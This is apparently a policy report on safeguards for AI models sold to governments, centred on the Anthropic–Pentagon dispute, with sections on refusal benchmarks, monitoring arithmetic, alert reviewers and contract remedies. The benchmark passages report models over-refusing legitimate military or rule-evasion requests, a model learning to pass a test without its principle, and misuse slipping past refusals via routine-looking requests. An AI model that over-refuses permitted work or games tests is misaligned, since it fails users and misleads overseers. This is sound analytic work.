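| Trained refusals | Yes | Some alignment training may remain; the extent isn't public | Yes; OpenAI says it supplies no "guardrails off" models |
| Filters | Detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes block it | Give prompts a risk score but can't block | OpenAI runs and updates them |
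| Logs | Anthropic's safeguards can flag harmful use | Anthropic can't see the prompts or the scores | What OpenAI can read isn't public |
| Staff | Anthropic's own | Anthropic supplies the model and answers feedback | Cleared engineers, with safety researchers "in the loop" |
| Updates | Anthropic decides | The Pentagon and cloud providers test and approve each new model | OpenAI updates the filters; who approves new models isn't public |
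| Cutting off access | Yes | Impossible once the model is deployed | OpenAI may terminate after a breach; the technical means aren't public |
| Source of the facts | Court order and Anthropic | Court order | OpenAI's own description |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had almost no part in running Claude Gov after handing it over. The deployed model couldn't change on its own, and Anthropic couldn't alter it or shut it down. Updating it meant training a new model and completely replacing the old one. Before approving a replacement, the Pentagon and the cloud providers tested it on prompts resembling real work. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised those tests.

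These facts come largely from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic had a reason to stress how little control it had, because the Pentagon was accusing it of being a potential saboteur. But the government offered no evidence against the declaration and relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing in its own argument, so his account is about as reliable as public evidence on a classified system can be.

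### Conflicting descriptions of the two arrangements

Early accounts of Claude Gov described Anthropic as having much more power over the model. In a memo of March 2, 2026, Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could try to disable the model or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. He repeated the warning in a court declaration on March 17. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped it and discussed only the risk in new versions. The government's lawyers eventually told the court that live access was not the department's "true concern".

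Tillipman, writing in March, likewise credited OpenAI's deal with removing the risk that a supplier would disable its model mid-operation. That risk may have existed under the terms Anthropic was seeking, but the company had no way to disable the Claude Gov deployment that the Pentagon was already running.

OpenAI claimed in February that other developers had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" on national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. The court's findings largely support this claim for Claude Gov. Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to the press. Each company was defending its own deal at the time.

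OpenAI's arrangement gives it more technical control on paper. Because the model stays in the cloud, nobody can load it onto a drone that has to work without a connection, and OpenAI relies on this to rule out fully autonomous weapons. Keeping the model in the cloud does much less to prevent domestic surveillance, which an agency can carry out from a data centre. Protection against surveillance depends on the filters and the cleared staff. OpenAI hasn't published what its filters screen for, how often they block a request, or how many people it has on the work.

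The Pentagon also has to tolerate the filters. According to Tillipman, Altman told employees he hoped that having the best models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". If a rival's model becomes better, or just as good with fewer interruptions, the government will have less reason to accept OpenAI's filters.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

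One document suggests that the Pentagon also wanted fewer trained refusals. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported on an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 prototype contract, which the outlet obtained through its records lawsuit. The updated version lists "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's required deliverables and defines them as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a contract version with the same number, P00003.

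OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft, that OpenAI had rejected the wording, and that the signed contract didn't contain it.

The government's account changed several times. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested that the document might be a draft and promised a full explanation, but stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer said that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow at some point. A Pentagon spokesperson later said that the phrase appears in no "active" contract with OpenAI.

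The denials may well be true, since a records office can release the wrong file. But The Intercept asked for final contracts only, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. The outlet is also suing OpenAI over copyright, though that doesn't alter the documents. The contract update of February 27 has a section with the same heading, but the government has redacted all of its text. Releasing that text would largely settle the matter.

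Even on OpenAI's account, the Pentagon proposed the wording, but its meaning is less clear. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks it probably refers to a model with few or no safeguards. A milder reading is that the Pentagon wanted a model that would stop declining ordinary military work. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused to help The Intercept prioritise targets for drone strikes, a routine task for an air force. A model could help with that and still refuse to grade citizens' loyalty, but the phrase "minimal refusal rates" doesn't distinguish between the two tasks. A developer given such a request should ask for a list of the refusals the customer wants removed.

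### Tests of whether models refuse to help people take power

The value of a trained refusal depends on how often it works. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, on 576 requests for help in shifting power. In some, the user gained power at nobody's expense; in others, somebody lost power and the user gained nothing; and in others, the user took power from somebody else. Another 192 requests shifted no power but were of kinds that models often decline.

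| Type of request | Average share refused |
|---|---|
| User gains, nobody loses | 3.1% |
| Somebody else loses, user gains nothing | 14.5% |
| User takes power from somebody else | 23.6% |
| The same, when one individual loses power | 13.8% |
| The same, when a whole society loses power | 41.3% |
| Control requests that shift no power | 20.3% |

The models evidently responded to how many people stood to lose power, since they refused the control requests no more often when a whole society was involved. They also refused power-shifting requests more often in government settings than in the average setting. But some models refused about 1% of all requests and others up to about 35%, so choosing a different supplier could matter more than anything in the usage policy.

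None of the requests involved anything illegal, and the right answer to some of them is probably to help, so 41.3% should not be read as a safety score. In one request, a new graduate wants to become the only official who sets the terms of a national research archive, terms that thousands of contributors might now decide by vote. That would be less democratic than the present arrangement, but much less serious than a coup. The test also covered only a single message, with the models' step-by-step reasoning turned off. In a preliminary check on eight models, they refused less often with reasoning turned on.

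In *The Dictatorship Eval*, a test closer to the surveillance scenario, the political scientist Andy Hall put 138 authoritarian requests to five public models in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half of them and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. But when the request looked routine and only the surrounding material revealed its purpose, all five models helped almost every time. AI models scored the answers, and Hall had yet to check a sample against human judgement.

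The last result matters most for a government deployment, because an official who wants to misuse a model will seldom say so, and most of the work involved will look like database maintenance. Hall grants that a model that refused everything that *could* serve repression would be useless to honest officials, who also maintain databases.

Developers can train models to pass such a test. According to Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, Anthropic now uses it under the name "Undermining liberal democracy", and Claude Opus 4.8 scored better than earlier models. Hall wants new scenarios that developers can't see in advance, since a model may learn to pass the test without learning the principle behind it. He also expects a powerful official to find a way around any model's guardrails.

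Neither Hall nor Martorell and colleagues reported results for Claude Gov or the models OpenAI supplies to classified networks. Their results may not apply to these models, because a government version may have different training, instructions and filters. Only the developer and the customer can run the same tests on the version officials use.

Refusals can also protect the people in power. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that models declined 75.4% of requests for help in getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models often recognised the problem with the rule and declined anyway. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models were much more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about another country, and were wary of collective action even when it supported the government. Tests of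 a government version should check that it helps an official who asks how to report an unlawful order to the legislature.

### A thousand false alarms a day

Models often miss the purpose of a request, so monitoring has to catch some of the abusive requests they don't refuse. Suppose a government network handles one million queries a day, ten of them abusive, and has a very good monitor that detects 99% of abusive queries and wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent ones.

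- Real abuses flagged: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alerts that are real: 9.9 ÷ 1,009.9 ≈ 1%

The reviewers would see about a hundred false alarms for every true one. At ten minutes each, the alerts would take 168 hours a day to review, which is full-time work for 21 people. Reviewers who repeatedly find nothing wrong are also likely to start skimming.

The false alarm rate affects the workload much more than the detection rate does, as two alternatives show. The numbers are invented, and those in the third row depend on the optimistic assumption that the two checks make unrelated mistakes.

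| Monitor | Real abuses flagged | False alarms | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 9.9 | 1,000 | 168 hours |
| 90% detection, 0.01% false alarms | 9 | 100 | 18 hours |
| First monitor, then a second check that keeps 90% of real alerts and 5% of false ones | 8.9 | 50 | 10 hours |

Letting one abusive query in ten go undetected cuts the review work by about nine tenths. This is worthwhile if abuse comes in large jobs, because the monitor needs to catch only part of each job. Grouping alerts by account helps for the same reason. If 50,000 people share the million daily queries equally, each sends 20, and about one person in fifty sets off a false alarm each day. An account that sent 10,000 requests to grade residents' loyalty would set off 500 alerts even if the monitor caught only one request in twenty.

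Grouping doesn't help with small abuses. The search for worshippers at a Tulsa mosque took one query, so a monitor would have to detect the abuse from that query alone. Grouping also works poorly in a counterterrorism unit, where legitimate work sets off alerts all day.

Audits of searches in existing surveillance databases show that logs can help catch abuse. The FBI may search some of the communications that the NSA collects from foreigners abroad, and Justice Department lawyers audit those searches. According to a court opinion released in 2023, the auditors found that an analyst had run a search covering more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst suspected foreign influence, but only eight of the search terms had enough of a foreign connection to justify their use. The auditors caught this after the search had run, and they could do so because they worked outside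 the FBI and had the right to read its records.

### Who is cleared to read the alerts

A person needs a security clearance to read a classified alert, and the agency must also decide that they need the information for their work. Clearances can take many months, as Anthropic's did, so nobody can assemble a team of outside reviewers after a scandal has begun.

| Reviewer | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
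| The agency's own staff | Know the missions and can act at once | Answer to the officials whose orders they are checking |
| The developer's cleared staff | Know the model and have a different employer | The government can withdraw their clearances |
| An inspector general | Has legal powers to investigate and reports to the legislature | The head of government may be able to dismiss them |
| Cleared staff of a legislature | Independent of the executive | Few in number, and unlikely to read alerts daily |

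The inspector general, an official who audits a department from inside it, looks like the best main reviewer for a US deployment. But in January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others, so a copy of the log should also go to the legislature's intelligence committee, on a system the agency can't edit. The committee's staff would need to be able to open the log when somebody complained or the inspector general suddenly left, but they wouldn't have to read it every day.

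This might take little extra engineering. For example, the Pentagon could have given an inspector general access to the risk scores from Claude Gov's monitor without adding a connection to the company or affecting the model's answers. It isn't public whether anyone in the government looked at the scores.

Complete logs would be valuable to a foreign spy because they show what every analyst was working on. They could also help an agency's leaders find an employee who asked the model how to report them. Storing the alerts and sealing the full text until an investigator asks for it would reduce both risks.

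### The military's need for reliability

Armed forces have good reasons to dislike refusals, since soldiers will stop asking a model that refuses nearly all their questions. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions that US Army veterans wrote to be realistic and common. GPT 5.2 answered 4.2% of them, Claude 4.5 Opus 39.2% and DeepSeek R1 66.7%.

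The veterans chose questions that a model might classify as unsafe, so these figures don't describe ordinary military use. The researchers also work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models, and they argue for "zero refusals". Refusals were much rarer in *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test based on military rules and doctrine, where even the model that refused most declined only 1.7% of the questions. But those refusals tended to concern serious matters, such as when troops may open fire or how they must treat detainees. Refusing such questions could leave a soldier without the legal guidance that would prevent a crime.

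*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes giving the state control of the refusal rules, the logs, the choice of model version and the final approval of any action, and making the supplier's model a replaceable part. The argument is conceptual, with no experiments, but the worry about relying on a supplier is reasonable, since the supplier could change or withdraw a model that an army has come to depend on.

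Their design addresses the problem of an unreliable supplier, but it would leave an abusive ministry in charge of every safeguard against itself. "The state" includes more than the ministry. An inspector general, a court or a legislature could hold the logs or have to approve any change to the refusal rules, and the supplier would still have no role in military operations.

### Which safeguards to keep

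A single blocking policy for the whole government makes little sense, because delay does far more harm in some uses than in others. An air defence crew may have only seconds to act, so a monitor there should record activity and never block it. A job that ranks a million residents can wait until the next day for someone to check it. Blocking is therefore much easier to justify on systems connected to records about a country's own residents, and the developer can offer to leave it off elsewhere. This requires separate deployments, or at least separate accounts, because a single request doesn't reliably show which kind of use it comes from.

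A short list of fixed refusals suits the same systems. It could cover ranking residents by political loyalty, looking for grounds to investigate people chosen for their politics, and identifying worshippers or reporters' sources. The list should be short because every entry will cause some legitimate requests to be refused. If the refusals wrongly stopped 0.01% of a million daily queries, they would block 100 legitimate tasks a day. Honest users need a quick way to get a mistaken refusal lifted, such as an override that two named officials must approve and that is reported directly to the inspector general. Two officials could still abuse the override, but they would have to work together and leave a record, neither of which would be necessary with an unmonitored model.

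The developer should disclose every refusal on the list and test the list with the customer before delivery. The Pentagon's remaining complaint against Anthropic was that a future version might contain hidden changes, and an undisclosed refusal would look like one. The district court read the supply-chain law as aimed at covert acts, not open disagreement over terms. But Anthropic's designation shows that a developer can be punished even when it is open about its refusals.

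A developer that can't host its model on the classified network should assume that it won't be able to see or stop any use of the model after delivery. Before handing over the weights, it therefore has to decide what the model will refuse, how its use will be monitored and who will read the logs. The developer shouldn't count on adding safeguards with the next model, because the government can reject that model and keep using the old one.

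## Enforcing the limits when the government objects

Suppose a developer finds in its logs that an interior ministry has used its model to grade residents' loyalty, which the contract forbids. If a company broke its terms this way, the developer would suspend its account, and the company could sue. A ministry has other ways to respond, and it can use some of them before a court reviews the contract.

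### Powers that ordinary customers lack

A US agency can end almost any contract "for convenience", even if the supplier has done nothing wrong, and owes it only for work already done and the cost of winding up. In a negotiated contract, the contracting officer can also order certain changes without the supplier's consent. The supplier has no matching freedom, and federal contracts normally require it to keep working during a dispute. A developer that shuts off a model over a suspected breach may therefore itself be in default.

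Under an "any lawful use" clause, the agency's own lawyers decide whether a search is lawful, and the agency can run it the same day. A developer that disagrees has to get someone to overrule them, which is difficult if the facts are secret. In 1991 the Navy cancelled a stealth aircraft called the A-12 and demanded about $1.35 billion back from its two manufacturers, which replied that the government had withheld what it knew about stealth technology. No court could examine that defence without exposing military secrets, so in 2011 the Supreme Court left both sides where they were. The same outcome in a dispute over a classified model would let the ministry keep its list of names.

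A government can also compel supply. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president require companies to accept orders for national defence and fill them first. It is unclear how far the law can override the terms of an AI contract. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject such an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, unless the department directs otherwise. A developer could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. Forcing a developer to retrain a model would be harder to justify, since the same rules excuse a company from supplying things it doesn't make.

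Other democracies have similar powers. In early 2025 Britain reportedly served Apple with a secret order for access to customers' encrypted backups. Apple could not legally confirm that the order existed, and it withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users.

### Remedies under each type of contract

| Contract type | What the developer can do about a breach | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
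| Commercial purchase | File a claim with the agency, then appeal to a board or the Court of Federal Claims | It must usually keep the service running meanwhile |
| Central catalogue order | The same | The catalogue's terms may override the usage policy |
| Negotiated federal contract | The same | The agency can order some changes by itself |
| Other Transaction agreement | Whatever the agreement provides, often an appeal to a senior official | The standard disputes law doesn't apply |
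| Sale through an integrator | Act against the integrator | It has no contract with the government |

The contracting officer, who works for the agency that the developer is complaining about, rules first on a claim. The officer has 60 days to decide a large claim or set a later date for the decision. An appeal can easily take more than a year, and the agency will have finished its search long before then.

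Winning the claim might not stop the use either. Boards and the Court of Federal Claims can interpret the contract's terms and award money, but they generally can't order an agency to stop the use. The developer would also struggle to prove a loss. If an agency pays on time but uses the model to search for worshippers, the harm falls on the worshippers, who aren't parties to the contract. A copyright claim wouldn't stop the use, because a federal statute limits the owner to compensation when the infringer is the government.

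Other Transaction agreements give the two sides the most freedom to negotiate better terms, because they can write their own disputes process. They could agree, for example, that the developer may suspend one account without defaulting on the rest. But a right to suspend is useful only to a developer that can switch the model off, by hosting it or in some other way, and Anthropic could not do so at the Pentagon.

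### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California contains the fullest account of the dispute. In fall 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic it would have to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. From December 4 to March 4, Amodei and Emil Michael traded emails and draft wording. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law had not been written with AI surveillance in mind.

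Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that Claude is essential to it.

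Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and similar agencies. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

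The paperwork came afterwards. Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page risk memo dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. Anthropic received a letter about the determination on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

Hegseth had invoked two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers national security systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges under it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9.

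By then many civilian agencies had stopped using Claude. More than a hundred corporate customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner had switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they remained in place, would cost it multiple billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Its Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, so it stood to lose at least ten times that amount from other customers.

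The military kept using Claude in the meantime. Hegseth said in his announcement that Anthropic would keep supplying it for up to six months, and a Pentagon memo gave units 180 days to remove it. By Michael's count, about a tenth of the classified work had still not moved in September. Officials who really feared sabotage would presumably have removed it faster, although replacing software during a war is also dangerous.

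### Opposite rulings from two courts

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures against Anthropic on March 26. In Washington, three judges declined on April 8 to suspend the other designation. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a University of Michigan database of lawsuits, quotes their reasoning. They considered the risk of financial harm to one company "relatively contained", and did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war.

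The final rulings also favored opposite sides. The D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), less than a month after Lin ruled for Anthropic.

| | California court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
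| What that person might do | Sabotage, add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Developer's control | None once the model is deployed | Restrictions it trains in beforehand |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Too late | Prompt enough |
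| Result | For Anthropic | For the government |

Besides the designation, Lin ruled on Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban. It also accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of the company as its only justification. In his memo, Michael attributed that distrust largely to Anthropic's statements in the press, so Lin concluded that the government had punished protected speech. She also found procedural failures. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, the negotiator, had written this one. Nobody had explained why a milder step, such as ending the contract, would not be enough.

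One of Lin's strongest points concerns the government's stated fear that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. If the government did fear this, Anthropic's signing the "lawful use" clause on February 27 would not have removed the danger, and the Pentagon would have been willing to buy from a company it considered a potential saboteur.

Anthropic admits that it trains Claude not to do certain things. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, noted that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. The D.C. Circuit held that this left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended", and that this uncertainty was a risk the statute covered, whether or not anyone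 intended sabotage.

The two courts describe some of the same events very differently. In Lin's account, the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control came from a commercial model, and Anthropic fixed the problem. The dispute over the operation, in her account, began when an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor a question. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection. Lin saw a cooperative supplier with an occasional misunderstanding, while the majority in Washington saw evidence that a supplier's rules could interfere with a mission. Both readings are possible, because a commander planning an attack may reasonably worry about a question that later turns out to be harmless.

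The 2018 act lets the Pentagon act first and give notice and reasons afterward if national security makes the matter urgent. Anthropic (2026) says in its brief that it received the determination on March 19, sixteen days after Hegseth signed it. The government did not decide Anthropic's request to reconsider until around the start of June. The majority considered this a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion. A developer's customers may therefore leave before it has a chance to respond.

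At the hearing in May, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", according to *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (Whitford, 2026). She later dissented over the act's definition of a supply-chain risk. Clearinghouse's summary says she argued that Anthropic met that definition, but that would be an odd reason to dissent, and the summary probably omits a "not".

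"Any person" in one statute plainly covers more than "an adversary" in the other, but that doesn't settle what "manipulate" means. Courts often interpret a general word at the end of a list by the words before it. Here those words are "sabotage", "maliciously introduce" and "extract data", which describe hostile acts. Openly telling a customer what a product won't do doesn't fit well with them. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats concerned it.

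The majority's reasoning could also apply to every AI supplier. At the hearing, Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that it was unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The same is true of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, so the Pentagon could presumably exclude any of them after a similar dispute. CCIA, a technology industry trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, makes this complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), saying that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

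The two rulings are compatible. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on those systems, but the government-wide ban and the wider boycott have no legal force. The D.C. Circuit counted trained refusals as part of the risk, which is awkward for a developer considering its own limits, because those refusals are often the only safeguard it can be sure of on a closed network. Developers therefore have one more reason to disclose trained refusals and test them with the agency before delivery.

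On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that it would probably agree. Morse notes that the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and appeals courts turn down nearly all such requests, though this one raises an important question on which a judge dissented. Even a win would come late, because the Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude passed about three weeks before the September ruling and a new hearing would probably run well into 2027.

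### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft found it much easier to enforce its terms against a foreign military. In August 2025 The Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's main signals intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. The system had been running since 2022, and much of the data was in a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands.

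Microsoft had not found this itself. In May 2025, after months of employee protests, it announced that a review had found no evidence of anyone using its technology to harm people in Gaza. The journalists learned more because they had obtained leaked Microsoft documents and had sources inside Unit 8200. Microsoft then hired outside lawyers for a second review. Because Microsoft's privacy commitments forbid opening a customer's files, this review relied on the company's own business records, such as accounts, emails and internal documents. These supported parts of the reporting, including the storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services.

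On September 25, seven weeks after the story, Microsoft's president Brad Smith told employees that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He cited Microsoft's standard terms, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. The rest of Microsoft's business with the ministry continued, including its cybersecurity work.

The effect on the surveillance is less certain. According to The Guardian, the unit moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the August story, and sources expected the data to go to Amazon's cloud. If so, the surveillance may have continued without Microsoft. The unit had also used Microsoft's cloud for three years before anyone objected.

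Microsoft still had three advantages over Anthropic. It hosted the service, so it could disable parts of it. Its general terms banned mass surveillance, and the ministry hadn't negotiated an exception. Israel could also do little to a foreign company beyond buying less from it. A US developer that had handed a model over to the Pentagon under special terms would have none of these advantages. It is therefore least able to enforce its limits against its own government, whose abuses would also do the most damage to domestic checks on power.

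### The case against a supplier's veto

The government objects that a supplier able to block lawful operations has itself become an unaccountable power. Hegseth put this most bluntly when he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military, and said that the president and the American people would decide the fate of their armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a programme's budget, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive.

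Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in Washington, while fifteen supported Anthropic. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that a company is free to criticise the government and turn down its business. He objects to a supplier taking the business and then reserving control over lawful uses, because the military can't plan around a tool that might not be available. As an example, Michael said that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. Waiting for that call would be unacceptable for an air defence crew.

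The argument is more persuasive when the supplier is someone other than Anthropic. In September 2022, Elon Musk refused to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for a Ukrainian drone attack on the Russian fleet. He later said that agreeing would have made his company complicit in a major act of war. Whether or not he was right, one businessman had determined the outcome of an ally's operation. The same company now supplies the Pentagon with Grok. Anyone who welcomes Anthropic's veto because they share its values would have to accept Musk's as well.

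The government has two further arguments. There are only a few frontier developers, so if all of them adopted the same restriction, it would in effect be a national law on military AI. A developer's owners can also influence how it uses a veto. Anthropic's investors include funds from Qatar and Abu Dhabi, and an American general might fairly ask whether a supplier with such shareholders should have a say in operations in the Gulf.

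The usual reply is that a company controls only its own product. Hegseth said that he had many other vendors to choose from, and Lin confirmed that the Pentagon could pick whichever it liked. This answers the complaint about democracy fairly well, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about reliability, because the military needed months to replace Claude, and a supplier that is hard to replace in the middle of a war has something like a veto.

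The facts also weaken the government's version. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance and customers praised Claude. The phone call Michael described was an offer to relax a limit in an emergency, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. Besides, a veto over future contracts doesn't justify everything the government did. If the problem is that Anthropic won't sell what the Pentagon wants, the Pentagon can stop buying without frightening off Anthropic's other customers.

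Leaving the matter to voters and courts also assumes that the government hasn't weakened them. At Lin's hearing, the government's lawyer declined to say whether ending a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president would be unconstitutional. That answer would give a supplier reason to doubt that the ordinary checks on the government were secure.

The government is right, though, that a developer shouldn't have a discretionary veto during an operation, when it knows little about the situation and delay can kill people. A developer can avoid claiming one by fixing its limits before the sale, telling the customer exactly what the model will refuse, and letting someone else settle disputes. Limits set this way are closer to a product specification than a veto, and a government that dislikes them can decide not to buy.

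### When a limit can be enforced

A few practical conditions explain most of the difference between Microsoft's result and Anthropic's. The table also includes OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, as OpenAI describes it.

| Condition | Anthropic at the Pentagon | OpenAI at the Pentagon | Microsoft and Unit 8200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone outside the agency can discover a breach | No | Possibly, through its cleared staff | Yes, but only through leaks |
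| The developer can cut off the use | No | Probably, as it hosts the model | Yes |
| The contract supports cutting it off | Only through partners | OpenAI may terminate after a breach | Yes, under the standard terms |
| The customer has little power to retaliate | No | No | Yes |
| The customer can't easily switch suppliers | Only for some months | No, as it has other suppliers | No, if the data did move |

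A developer can improve some of these before signing the contract. If it hosts the model and splits domestic work into separate accounts, it can suspend one use and leave the rest running. The contract has to state that a suspension isn't a default, since the standard clauses would otherwise require the service to continue. It should also name a person with a security clearance, such as a retired judge, who will decide within a few days whether the suspension stands.

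An agreed exit plan also helps. Both supply-chain statutes require the government to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. If the contract sets out a six-month handover to another supplier, with the developer's cooperation, the government already has such a measure and will find it harder to justify a designation. The plan doesn't guarantee protection, since the D.C. Circuit upheld this designation even though Amodei had offered his help.

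Retaliation is the condition that a developer can do least about, and it should estimate the cost before the first disagreement. Anthropic's example suggests that the developer should add up the revenue from every customer that also works for the government and estimate how many would leave within a month, rather than use the contract's price. A developer that couldn't survive losing those customers will probably give way when a minister sets a deadline, whatever its contract says.

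If several other suppliers hold to the same published limit, punishing all of them would leave the government without a good model. A shared limit would also give the government more reason to complain of private lawmaking. It would have less reason if the limit were short and covered only uses aimed at domestic checks on its power.

If nobody outside the agency can discover a breach, or the developer can't stop one, a limit may still influence honest officials, who generally try to follow the contracts they sign. But it offers very little protection against a minister who intends to break it. When deciding whether to sell, a developer in that position should assume the limit isn't in the contract.

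## Judging whether the government's own rules can replace the developer's

A developer that can't enforce its own limits might hope that the law will restrain governments instead. Governments claim that it already does. When the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use", it was in effect saying that the law constrains officials well enough and that a supplier's extra limits only hinder them.

American officials can point to a constitutional amendment, two statutes, an executive order and a Pentagon directive on weapons. Until recently they could also point to an October 2024 presidential memorandum with a list of prohibited AI uses. President Trump replaced it in June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Five tests help to show whether a rule like these can take the place of a contractual limit:

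1. Is it binding? Someone outside the agency should be able to make officials obey it or punish them if they don't.
2. Does it name the use? A ban on "unlawful surveillance" forbids only what the law already forbids.
3. Who can change it, and would anyone find out?
4. Who checks compliance, and do they answer to the people they are checking?
5. Can anyone outside the government see the result?

| Rule | Binding? | Names the use? | Who can change it? | Who checks? | What outsiders see |
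|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Yes | No | Nobody in government alone, though judges reinterpret it | Judges, if a case reaches them | Court rulings |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) | Yes, with criminal penalties | No, it mainly covers collection | Congress | A special court and Justice Department auditors | Redacted opinions |
| Executive Order 12333 | Inside the executive only | No | The president, perhaps secretly | Agency lawyers, inspectors general, committees | The order and some procedures |
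| Posse Comitatus Act | Yes, but prosecutions are almost unknown | No, it covers soldiers doing police work | Congress | Courts, afterwards | Court rulings |
| Directive 3000.09 | Inside the Pentagon only | Yes, for weapons | The Pentagon | Senior officials, with notices to Congress | The text but not the reviews |
| October 2024 list | No longer in force | Yes | The president, who revoked it | Agencies' own AI officers | The text |
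| NSPM-11 | Inside the executive only | Only "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance | The president | Commanders and agency heads | The memo but not its classified annex |

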